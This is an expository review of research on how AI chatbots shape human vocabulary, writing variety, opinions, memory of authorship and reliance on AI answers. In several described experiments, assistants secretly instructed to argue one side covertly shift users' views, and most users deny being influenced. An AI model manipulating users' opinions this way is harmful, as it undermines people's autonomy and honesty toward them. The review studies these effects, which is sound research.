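The timing suggests that the decline of "delve" in speech is at least partly due to people avoiding the word. The decline began around the time GPT-4o became free to use, and GPT-4o still favoured "delve" heavily. If the only cause were models using the word less, we would also expect its use in speech to return to its old level, but in several kinds of podcast it fell below that level. However, the old level is an estimate that becomes less reliable with each year after 2022. "Meticulous" may have lasted because fewer people recognise it as an AI word, but nobody has tested that.

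### Picking up a chatbot's word in a few minutes

Yakura and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 496 people to test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's vocabulary. The chatbot described one of six pictures, and participants guessed which one it was, then described the correct picture aloud. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to use only one randomly chosen word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair".

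During the game, participants used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot and still used its word 58% of the time, compared with 23% for the alternative. Finally, when choosing between the two words to label a picture, they picked the chatbot's word on 63% of trials, where 50% would mean no influence. Only 15 of the 496 participants said they had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

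Participants were randomly assigned the words they saw, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. It is less clear how much of the difference was internalisation. Participants gave their later descriptions for an imagined future player of the same game, so some may have kept using words that had worked. The effect was much smaller when they chose between labels, a task further removed from the game. The words were also ones most people already know, and three minutes is short compared with the months over which "delve" spread. Still, unlike the podcasts, the experiment provides direct evidence that people can carry a chatbot's wording into speech after the chat has ended. People pick up words from human conversation partners to a similar degree.

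### Models make different writers sound more alike

Homogenisation would require a loss of variety across whole texts, not just a few borrowed words. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss in more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. Its best-known result is that language models reduce the variance in writing complexity by 21 to 50%.

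Researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro, all now outdated, rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv papers from before ChatGPT. They gave each text a complexity score and found that the variance of the scores fell by 21 to 50% after rewriting. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so the typical distance from the mean shrank by roughly 11 to 29%. This doesn't mean that human writing has become that much more uniform, because the experiment compared old texts with the models' rewrites of them.

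The instruction was either to rephrase a text or to correct its syntax and grammar. Variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve main combinations of model, instruction and source. It rose in one of the other two, where Llama 3 corrected the arXiv papers.

The study also followed what people posted, and those results are harder to interpret. Only one of the three collections, articles from the local news site Patch, shows a clear drop in variability when ChatGPT appeared, although Scimex's press summary, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), describes a sharp drop at that point. On arXiv, the variance was already falling before ChatGPT and fell almost three times as fast afterwards. On Reddit, a clear decline began after the release.

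Sourati and colleagues then tested whether adding a detector's estimate of the share of AI-written text predicted later variance better than past variance alone. It did on arXiv and Reddit but not on Patch, the one collection with a sudden drop. The Reddit test used 20 months of history to predict each month, which left little data for judging the predictions. These trends are compatible with an effect of AI on writing, but the rewriting experiment is much better evidence of one.

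Rewriting also made it harder to infer an author's traits from a text. The researchers trained classifiers to predict age group, gender, politics, personality, empathy or moral values from the original texts, then tested them on the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by about 0.06 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. For age group it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely better than guessing. When the classifiers were wrong, they more often took authors for older people, men and Democrats. Since the classifiers were trained only on original texts, some of the loss may reflect unfamiliar prose rather than missing clues. People who would rather not reveal their age or politics might welcome the change, but it could hinder a psychologist looking for signs of depression in someone's writing.

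### Essays with less of an opinion

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) were more interested in what the writer ends up saying. They asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini to use however they liked. Of those with access, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves and 27 relied heavily on the chatbot.

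The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without a chatbot. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written without a chatbot had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' would have been. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with them as the other participants were with theirs.

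The study randomly assigned access to a chatbot, but participants with access chose how much to use it. Someone without a firm view about money may be more likely to write a neutral essay and also more willing to let a chatbot write it. Light users' essays were much like those of people without a chatbot, perhaps because light use is harmless or because people who choose it have more to say. The result also depends partly on how a GPT model classified which essays were neutral.

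The second part of the study avoids the problem of self-selection. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after receiving an expert's comments. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku and compared the revisions. The students made small changes in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, towards a style that none of the students had used. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and increased adjectives by 40 to 87%.

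Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model instructed to correct only the grammar changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the reason but keeps the conclusion. The researchers picked this example to make their point, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

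This seems to contradict Sourati and colleagues, who found that rewriting preserved meaning. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the original and rewritten versions. 87% of the comparisons scored above 0.95, where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. But such a score depends heavily on subject matter, so an essay about self-driving cars can still score high after one of its reasons is reversed. The two results are compatible if models usually keep the topic and most of the content but sometimes lose the writer's position.

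The same thing can happen when the writer is an expert with a reputation to protect. Abdulhai and colleagues compared pairs of reviews for about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. In each pair, a detector had classed one review as human and the other as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human ones. (In their abstract, the researchers report a difference of a full point, which doesn't match these averages.) Human reviewers were more likely to comment on a paper's clarity, while the AI reviews mentioned reproducibility more than twice as often as the human ones. A scientist who submits an AI-generated review has let the model change which qualities count in a paper, even if her own standards haven't changed.

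### Is published writing losing variety?

If models make texts more alike when they rewrite them, published writing should be getting less varied as more people use models. Scientific prose is the best place to check this, because there is so much of it and it covers a long period.

*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) examines four collections of preprint abstracts and finds longer words, lower readability scores and less variation in how deeply sentences nest one phrase inside another. The changes are largest in papers about AI and language models but also appear in other fields.

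Much of this change began before chatbots. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) traces a move towards denser prose back to 1950. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested whether a classifier could guess authors' native languages from their scientific English. Its score fell by 10 to 12 points over three periods, but most of the fall came before language models, when machine translation based on neural networks was spreading. The later drop was not statistically significant.

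There is also evidence of growing variety. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied, and sentence length and rhythm stayed irregular. AI marker words peaked around 2024 and then faded. The prose became denser and harder to read, but this shift started before ChatGPT was available. Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models sped up an old trend. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) similarly finds that the vocabulary of arXiv abstracts has grown faster since 2023 than earlier trends would predict.

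Writing can become more homogenised even as the vocabulary of each text grows richer. Suppose two writers each use 100 different words and have 50 in common, so that together they use 150. After using a chatbot, each uses 120 words, and they have 100 in common. Each now has a larger vocabulary, but together they use only 140 words and sound more alike. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) cites research showing that newer models' texts tend to be more varied than those of older models, so newer models could well have this effect.

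Measuring homogenisation therefore requires comparing writers with one another. Kosch and colleagues did this by counting the phrases that different papers share. Shared phrasing began increasing in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, but was back at its historical level by 2026. This is some of the best evidence against a lasting loss of variety, though it covers a single conference whose authors know a lot about AI.

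### Does narrower language mean narrower thought?

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) make the main case for worrying about thought as well as language in their review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*. They argue that models favour common wording and learn from text that overrepresents wealthy English-speaking countries. People who use these models to write and solve problems gradually adopt the models' phrasing, perspectives and ways of reasoning. The researchers expect unusual perspectives to become rarer as a result. They also warn that models built to reason in explicit, linear steps may discourage people from thinking by intuition or association. Groups solve problems better when their members think differently, so losing that variety would hurt everyone.

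The podcast study supports the part of this argument about phrasing, but the claim that changes in phrasing lead to changes in thought is much less secure. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews evidence on how language affects the human mind. Words do influence perception. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers are quicker to tell the two apart, but they lose this advantage while doing another verbal task. But people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do algebra and work out what someone else is thinking. Since reasoning can survive the loss of most language, saying "delve" instead of "explore" is unlikely to damage it.

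People can also mean different things by the same word, so uniform wording may hide a good deal of variety in thought. Xie and Alanwar cite research that found between 5 and 13 distinct meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, most of whom assumed that everyone shared theirs.

Ideas can converge even when vocabulary doesn't change, because a chatbot offers many people similar suggestions. Kosch and colleagues cite two experiments on this. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with a model came up with more similar ideas as a group, even though each felt more productive. This convergence threatens variety of thought more directly than a shrinking vocabulary does, and asking people to avoid AI words would not prevent it.

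People who express a chatbot's ideas while using it may not think more narrowly afterwards. Abdulhai and colleagues didn't ask their heavy users to write a second essay without the chatbot, so nobody knows whether those people had lost their opinions about money or left them out of the essay.

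## How AI suggestions change opinions, and why people take them for their own

To find out whether a model changes what people think as well as what they write, researchers have to ask people for their opinions after they finish writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) did this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, using autocomplete, which suggests the next words and lets the writer accept them with a keystroke. They had 1,506 people in the United States write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others got suggestions from GPT-3, a model now long outdated, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

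People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers.

The assistants changed the posts much more than they changed opinions, by about half a standard deviation in the posts and about a fifth in the survey. With an effect of a fifth, a randomly chosen person who had used the favourable assistant would hold a more favourable opinion than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Some of the gap between posts and opinions is probably due to people accepting suggestions so they could finish sooner, since the assistant had more effect on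 the posts of those who wrote quickly. But it also affected people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had believed before it, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to it. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions similar, yet the assistants had a small effect on these answers too. Some people may have come to believe they had held their new opinion all along.

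### Autocomplete with a political slant

A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2026), covered more divisive topics in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes the set-up most fully in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

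In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second wrote with a GPT-3.5 assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third read a list of the assistant's arguments, then wrote without the assistant. Everyone then filled in a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics, to make the purpose harder to guess. On a five-point scale, the people who had written with the assistant were nearly half a point more in favour of testing than the unaided writers. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

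The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote, so the researchers could see how far each person's opinion moved. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and the assistant, now running GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant answering whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the assistant suggested text saying that it should be, because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants who used the assistant moved towards its position, while the opinions of those who wrote unaided did not change.

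On this scale, 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes. An average shift of half a point could mean that most people became slightly more favourable or that a minority changed sides. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told Science News that flipping an election takes only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. That makes the effect worth studying, but it doesn't mean AI suggestions will swing an election. The experiments measured survey answers on single issues, and voters hear from many sources that disagree with one another.

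### Why warnings failed

About three quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and Dolan reports that most denied that it had influenced their thinking. In the earlier experiment, only 10% of people whose views the assistant supported noticed that it was one-sided. Among people whose views it opposed, 30% noticed, but more than half still agreed that it was "reasonable and balanced".

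The question makes people seem somewhat less observant than they were, because it combines two things. Someone may see that every suggestion supports one side and still find each one reasonable. But the denials of influence are harder to explain away, since random assignment shows that the assistant did change the group's opinions.

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before the writing task and told others straight after it. Neither reduced the shift, though the researchers had expected both to protect people, as similar warnings have done against misinformation. The 1,097 participants were spread over several groups and four topics, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but the result does not support the idea that a short disclaimer under the text box would be enough.

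Warnings may work better against misinformation because readers can reject a specific false claim. The assistant mostly offered arguments, which can be sound even when they are chosen to support one side. A warned reader who checks each suggestion and finds nothing wrong will still not see the arguments the assistant left out.

### Persuaded by one's own words?

Psychologists have several explanations for why writing with a biased assistant would change someone's mind. People may be persuaded by their own writing, either because they adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written (cognitive dissonance) or because they infer their opinion from it (self-perception). The suggestions may also make certain arguments come to mind first when people answer the survey. Or people may trust the assistant and defer to it as they would to an expert.

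The best evidence on this comes from the group that read the list. They saw the same kind of arguments but wrote without the assistant, and their opinions shifted less, so reading the arguments can't account for the whole effect. But the list also differed from the assistant in timing and form. It appeared once, before the task, whereas the suggestions kept appearing just when the writer wanted a next sentence, and they continued the writer's own words. These differences alone could make the arguments more memorable, even if writing them down had no further effect.

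The researchers seem to have become more cautious in interpreting this comparison. In the preprint's abstract, they conclude that the influence comes partly from people putting biased viewpoints into their own writing. In the published abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, they say only that greater accessibility of the biased information doesn't fully explain the influence. Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify a mechanism.

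About 30% of participants in the first experiment never accepted a suggestion, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci says more loosely that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could just mean that the average shifted with them in the sample. Even if their opinions did shift when measured separately, that doesn't rule out self-persuasion, because someone who never presses the tab key can still read a suggestion, think it over and make the same point in her own words.

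In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues found that writers take up suggestions in this indirect way. They had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then replayed each session and asked what the writer had been thinking. The writers started with their own ideas, such as friends they had made during the pandemic, but a suggestion appeared whenever they paused to think. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one of them said. The writers then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is easier than coming up with a reason. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted one criticism after another because they "weren't wrong".

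These writers felt in control because they could reject or change any sentence, but they didn't control which topics came up. A writer can approve every line of an essay and still end up writing about fake news when she had meant to write about her hobbies.

Bhat and colleagues also sorted the text of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment into 20 topics. Seeing suggestions about a topic strongly predicted writing about it, even when the researchers excluded text that people had accepted from the assistant. This is partly because the assistant continues whatever the writer has typed, so someone who has just mentioned cyberbullying will probably see a suggestion about it. The interviews are therefore better evidence that suggestions introduce new topics, although they cover few people and rely on what those people remembered thinking.

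There is less evidence about the role of trust. In the 2023 experiment, 84% of people whose views the assistant supported thought it was knowledgeable, and only 15% of those whose views it opposed thought it was not. One of the 19 interviewees said the assistant's vocabulary made it sound like someone who had researched the subject, and that this was why they "kinda started believing in it". But neither group of experimenters varied how trustworthy the assistant seemed. The warnings are the closest thing to a test, because telling people a source is biased should lower their trust in it. If the warnings did lower trust, the fact that opinions still shifted as much suggests that trust was not the main cause.

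To separate these explanations, researchers would need an experiment that varies what people write while keeping what they read the same. For now, the most defensible conclusion is that interacting with the assistant changes opinions more than the arguments alone would.

### Repeating an AI's errors without the AI

Whether fracking is acceptable has no agreed answer, so these experiments can't show when the influence made people wrong. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) used a task with right answers. Participants checked images of tissue for an invented disease called Lindsay Syndrome. Each image showed 2,500 cells, some dark and some light. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half, it was positive if it had more light cells.

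Some participants also saw a label on each image that supposedly came from an AI. The labels were right for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for the other ten, which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, so the correct answer was a little harder to see but still clear. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the labels got an average of 2.21 of these ten images wrong, and those who didn't got 0.69 wrong. Individual scores varied so much that most people with the labels must have made few errors, while some followed the AI most of the time.

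Participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* changed about a third of their answers when an AI disagreed with them, so it isn't very surprising that people follow a label while it is on the screen. In their second experiment, Vicente and Matute therefore had 199 people classify 60 images, with AI labels shown to half of the people, and then had everyone classify 25 more images without labels. The people who had worked with the AI kept making its errors.

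This is internalisation of a bias, and it may have come about through ordinary learning. A person who repeatedly sees a usually reliable source label the same kind of image positive might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the rule has an exception. This suggests that people are more likely to inherit a consistent error than a random one.

The AI was fictional, the labels didn't come from a language model and the participants had no medical training. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Adam and colleagues in which a biased algorithm swayed experts as well as laypeople on how to respond to mental health emergencies, so expertise may not protect people much. But the people in that experiment had the advice in front of them, and doctors who have diagnosed a disease for years may be slower to adopt an AI's error than students who learned the rule ten minutes earlier.

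### Strengthening and reversing stereotypes

An AI's recommendations can also push people away from a bias they already have. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people on first impressions of strangers. Participants looked at photographs of young men and women and chose character traits that seemed to fit each face. Earlier raters had scored how strongly people associate each trait with men or women, so the researchers could calculate how stereotyped a participant's choices were.

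Participants first judged 24 faces alone and then 24 new ones with recommendations they believed came from an AI. When the recommendations followed gender stereotypes, participants' choices became more stereotyped. When the recommendations contradicted the stereotypes, the original bias in effect reversed. Recommendations that challenged stereotypes had less influence than those that reinforced them, perhaps because people more easily accept advice that matches their expectations. In the later experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote a short description of each person around the chosen traits, which made the challenging recommendations more persuasive than the traits alone had.

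Unlike Vicente and Matute, Allan and colleagues never asked participants to judge more faces after the recommendations had stopped. Their results therefore show how far people follow an AI's view of a stranger, but not whether the experiment weakened or strengthened participants' stereotypes. This limitation may matter little for an employer who consults an AI about every applicant, because the employer sees the recommendation when making each decision.

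### Forgetting whose idea it was

The writers with a biased autocomplete didn't notice its influence while it was happening. A person can also know that an idea came from a chatbot and later forget, or remember and choose not to say so. In all three cases, someone presents the model's contribution as their own, but the causes differ, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested whether people remember which ideas and wording came from a chatbot and which were their own. They gave 184 people eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and asked for five short ideas on each. Participants took their ideas from a chatbot's replies for half of the problems and worked alone on the rest. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again with the chatbot half of the time. About a week later,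 the researchers showed them the sentences and asked where each idea and its wording had come from. Fewer than one in ten participants had guessed that this was a memory test.

The researchers' statistical model gives these chances of a correct answer:

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
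| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, participants mostly claimed the idea as their own, so they identified its source correctly less often than chance. They were nearly as confident as when they had done everything themselves, averaging 80 out of 100 compared with 85. In these cases, they were slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

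The design partly explains why the score was so low. Participants saw the sentence but not the original idea, and 58% said they had sometimes used writing style as a clue. Style is misleading when a participant wrote the sentence but the chatbot supplied the idea. But people can be misled in the same way in everyday life. If someone writes up a chatbot's suggestion in her own words, the document she keeps looks entirely like her own work.

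Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a model that separates remembering from guessing. Among the items people recognised, they remembered the source of an idea about 39% of the time and the source of a sentence about 62% of the time. When they had to guess, they tended to claim ideas as their own and credit the chatbot with sentences. Yet when people had an idea themselves and let the chatbot phrase it, they credited the chatbot with the idea about a third of the time.

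The experiment had no group that worked with another person, so it can't show whether a chatbot causes more confusion than a colleague would. Psychologists have long known that people who brainstorm together later claim each other's ideas. But a colleague may remember who said what and object.

### Signing a text the AI wrote

People who remember exactly where a text came from may still put only their own name on it. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to create four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and publish them on a blog-style website. Participants wrote one postcard themselves, and GPT-3 wrote the text for the other three. They could change up to 30 words of one, choose another from three versions, and only accept the third as it was.

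Participants mostly felt that the three AI-written postcards belonged to the AI. But for each of these postcards, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned an AI in the website's empty author field, and most of the rest entered their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this gap between felt ownership and declared authorship the AI ghostwriter effect. It made no detectable difference whether the researchers had really trained the model on a participant's writing or had only said so.

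Forgetting can't explain this, because people filled in the field as they published the text. Some thought of the AI as a tool. Others expected a bad reaction, and one said people would be offended if they thought the sender couldn't be bothered to write. Seventeen of the 30 thought labelling AI-assisted text shouldn't be mandatory.

The habit extends to human ghostwriters. In a second study with 96 people, Draxler and colleagues told participants that either an AI or a human ghostwriter had written the postcard. The mismatch between ownership and authorship was larger when participants were told the ghostwriter was human. Signing someone else's words is also unusually acceptable on a postcard, because the name at the bottom traditionally shows who sent it, and people often sign greeting cards with printed verses. Both studies took place in 2022, before most institutions had rules about disclosing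 AI use. The same person might behave differently with an exam essay or a court filing, where a false signature has consequences.

Automatic records would help people who want to be honest but have forgotten what the AI contributed. Zindulka and colleagues describe one system, HaLLMark, that keeps a record of a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. Writers could still choose not to disclose that record. It would also miss some of the influence that Bhat and colleagues describe, because if a writer read a suggestion and then typed a sentence herself on the same topic, the record would list the sentence as her own.

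### Can readers tell?

If writers don't disclose that an AI helped them, readers have to judge from the text, and they are bad at it. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people did no better than chance or only slightly better. People do better when they see a human and an AI text side by side. In one study the paper cites, new teachers couldn't tell students' essays from generated ones, and experienced teachers did slightly better only when the essays were good. Both groups were overconfident, which is dangerous because a teacher's wrong guess can lead to an accusation of cheating.

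Milička and colleagues then tested whether people can learn to tell AI text from human text. They showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o in the same style, and asked which was human. Half of the participants found out after each pair whether they were right. This group became significantly more accurate, and their confidence came to match their performance better. The other group made most of their errors when they felt most confident. Many participants started with wrong ideas about AI text, such as how rigid or readable it would be.

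This is compatible with speakers dropping "delve" once it had a reputation as an AI word, because a word can attract suspicion without being a reliable sign of AI writing. People can be confident that a text sounds like a chatbot and be wrong about who wrote it, as the group without feedback often was. What readers learn from feedback may also go out of date, since it applies to the models they practised on. GPT-4o is now old, and each new model has different habits.

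### How long the effects last

Nobody has shown that an opinion shift from autocomplete lasts beyond the day it happens. Both groups of experimenters measured opinions in a survey after the writing task. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (May 2023) reported that the team was looking into how long the effect lasts. Three years later, Dolan's account of the follow-up still lists this as unknown, along with whether repeated exposure strengthens the effect. The second experiment measured opinions weeks apart, but the gap came before people used the assistant.

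Research on other attitudes suggests that the shift could fade. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites studies in which examples that contradict a stereotype briefly reduced people's implicit bias, but lasting change proved difficult. It contrasts these deep-seated attitudes with weaker ones, which new evidence can change more easily. If an assistant sways someone who has no firm view on fracking, the next article they read may easily sway them back. But the experiments exposed people only once, to an assistant instructed to argue for one side. Someone who writes with the same assistant every day is exposed repeatedly, usually without such instructions, so the influence differs from that in the experiments in both frequency and strength.

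People kept making the errors they had inherited from the AI through 25 more images. How long the effect on stereotypes lasts is unknown, because the researchers measured it only while the recommendations were visible. Of these results, only the confusion about whose idea was whose was measured after a delay, of about a week, and it concerns whether people remembered where an idea came from, not whether they agreed with it.

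These two kinds of result could still be connected. A person who forgets that an argument came from a biased assistant loses a reason to discount it. If people forget the source sooner than the argument, a warning would lose what little effect it had. To test this, researchers would have to ask people about their opinions and the source of their arguments some weeks after they had written with a biased assistant, which none of these experiments did.

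## How often people accept AI answers, right or wrong

The labels that misled Vicente and Matute's participants were usually right, so trusting them was not foolish. To judge whether people rely on an AI too much, researchers need to know how often people follow it, how often it is right and how well those people would have done without it.

### Measuring reliance

When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

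weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 40 sweets, hears an adviser say 60 and settles on 55. Her guess moved 15 of the 20 sweets towards the adviser's, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it outright. People usually give advice too little weight. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites a review which found that people move only about a third of the way towards an adviser, even when averaging the two answers would be more accurate.

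This measure doesn't suit questions with a fixed set of answers, because a person can't move partway from "bus" to "tram". Researchers can instead count how often people switch to the AI's answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), which studies an AI that sometimes declines to answer, asks participants to choose an option first and counts the advice as accepted if they switch to the AI's option. Other experiments don't collect a first answer and only count how often the final answer matches the AI's. This follow rate is easier to collect, but it includes people who would have given the same answer without the AI.

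A high follow rate is not in itself over-reliance, because the AI may be right. Rejecting it when it is right is under-reliance. Someone who never checks will often over-rely but never under-rely, and her accuracy will depend mostly on the AI's:

accuracy = f × a + (1 − f) × h

Here f is how often she follows the AI, a is how often the AI is right, and h is how often she is right on her own. Suppose she follows it 80% of the time and is right half of the time alone. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, her accuracy is 0.72 + 0.10, or 82%. If the AI is right 30% of the time and she follows it just as often, her accuracy is 0.24 + 0.10, or 34%.

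If a person is right in a fraction h of cases when working alone, the AI is right in a fraction a, and she follows the AI in a fraction f, then using the AI raises her accuracy by f × (a − h). Following the AI therefore helps whenever it is more accurate than she is. This formula applies if she is as likely to follow a wrong answer as a right one. If she can spot some of the AI's errors, she will do better than the formula predicts.

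### Puzzles with planted errors

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) controlled the AI's accuracy in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. They used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

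Participants could ask a chatbot running on GPT-4o for help with any question, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with the questions chosen at random. It always sounded confident and gave a short explanation.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no chatbot. The others had one and consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

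People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with it answered 71.0% correctly when it had the right answer, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, a loss of 14. These figures include questions where they didn't consult it. Since the chatbot's right and wrong answers were about equally common, people with it averaged about 51%, slightly better than people working alone. At these rates, having the chatbot would have raised overall accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

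The follow rate of 79.8% also overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves, and Shaw and Nave didn't ask people for an answer before they consulted it. If these people would have done as well alone as the group without the chatbot, about 46 in 100 of their answers would have been right. After wrong advice, at most 20 in 100 were. So the advice led them to get at least 26 in 100 answers wrong that they would have got right alone. That is more than half of the 46, but far fewer than 80. The number would be smaller if the people who consulted the chatbot were worse at puzzles than the group without it.

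Participants with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77% on average compared with 65% for those without it. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot. This may be more worrying than the errors, because people who feel sure have little reason to check.

People who reported more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a study in which people who saw an AI as knowledgeable or intelligent took more of its advice, but people who saw it as conscious did not. These are correlations, so they don't show that changing someone's view of the AI would change how much they rely on it.

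### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit answered correctly 71.3% of the time when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, compared with 80.0% and 20.4% for those without the limit. Correct advice more than made up for the lack of time, though these people had chosen to use the chatbot. The time limit had no clear effect on how well participants told right advice from wrong.

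In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer, along with entry in a $20 lottery, and were told after each question whether they had been right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had not just become more suspicious of the chatbot in general.

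The table shows how often people in the first and third experiments answered correctly.

| Group | No chatbot available | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduced uncritical acceptance, and the higher rejection rate supports them. But payment and feedback improved people's unaided answers more than their answers after wrong advice. Compared with having no chatbot, a wrong chatbot lowered people's scores by about 12 points without payment and feedback and about 19 points with them. The unaided figures come from only one question per participant, so the increase may be noise. Still, there is no sign here that wrong advice did less damage. People may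 have rejected more of it mainly because they were trying harder and solving more puzzles themselves.

The experiment can't separate the effects of money and feedback because the same people received both. This matters outside the laboratory, where many people have good reasons to get an answer right but hardly anyone learns within seconds whether a chatbot's answer was wrong.

### What counts as surrender

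Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which the person stays in control. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the same contrast to explain why calculators and chatbots might affect maths students differently.

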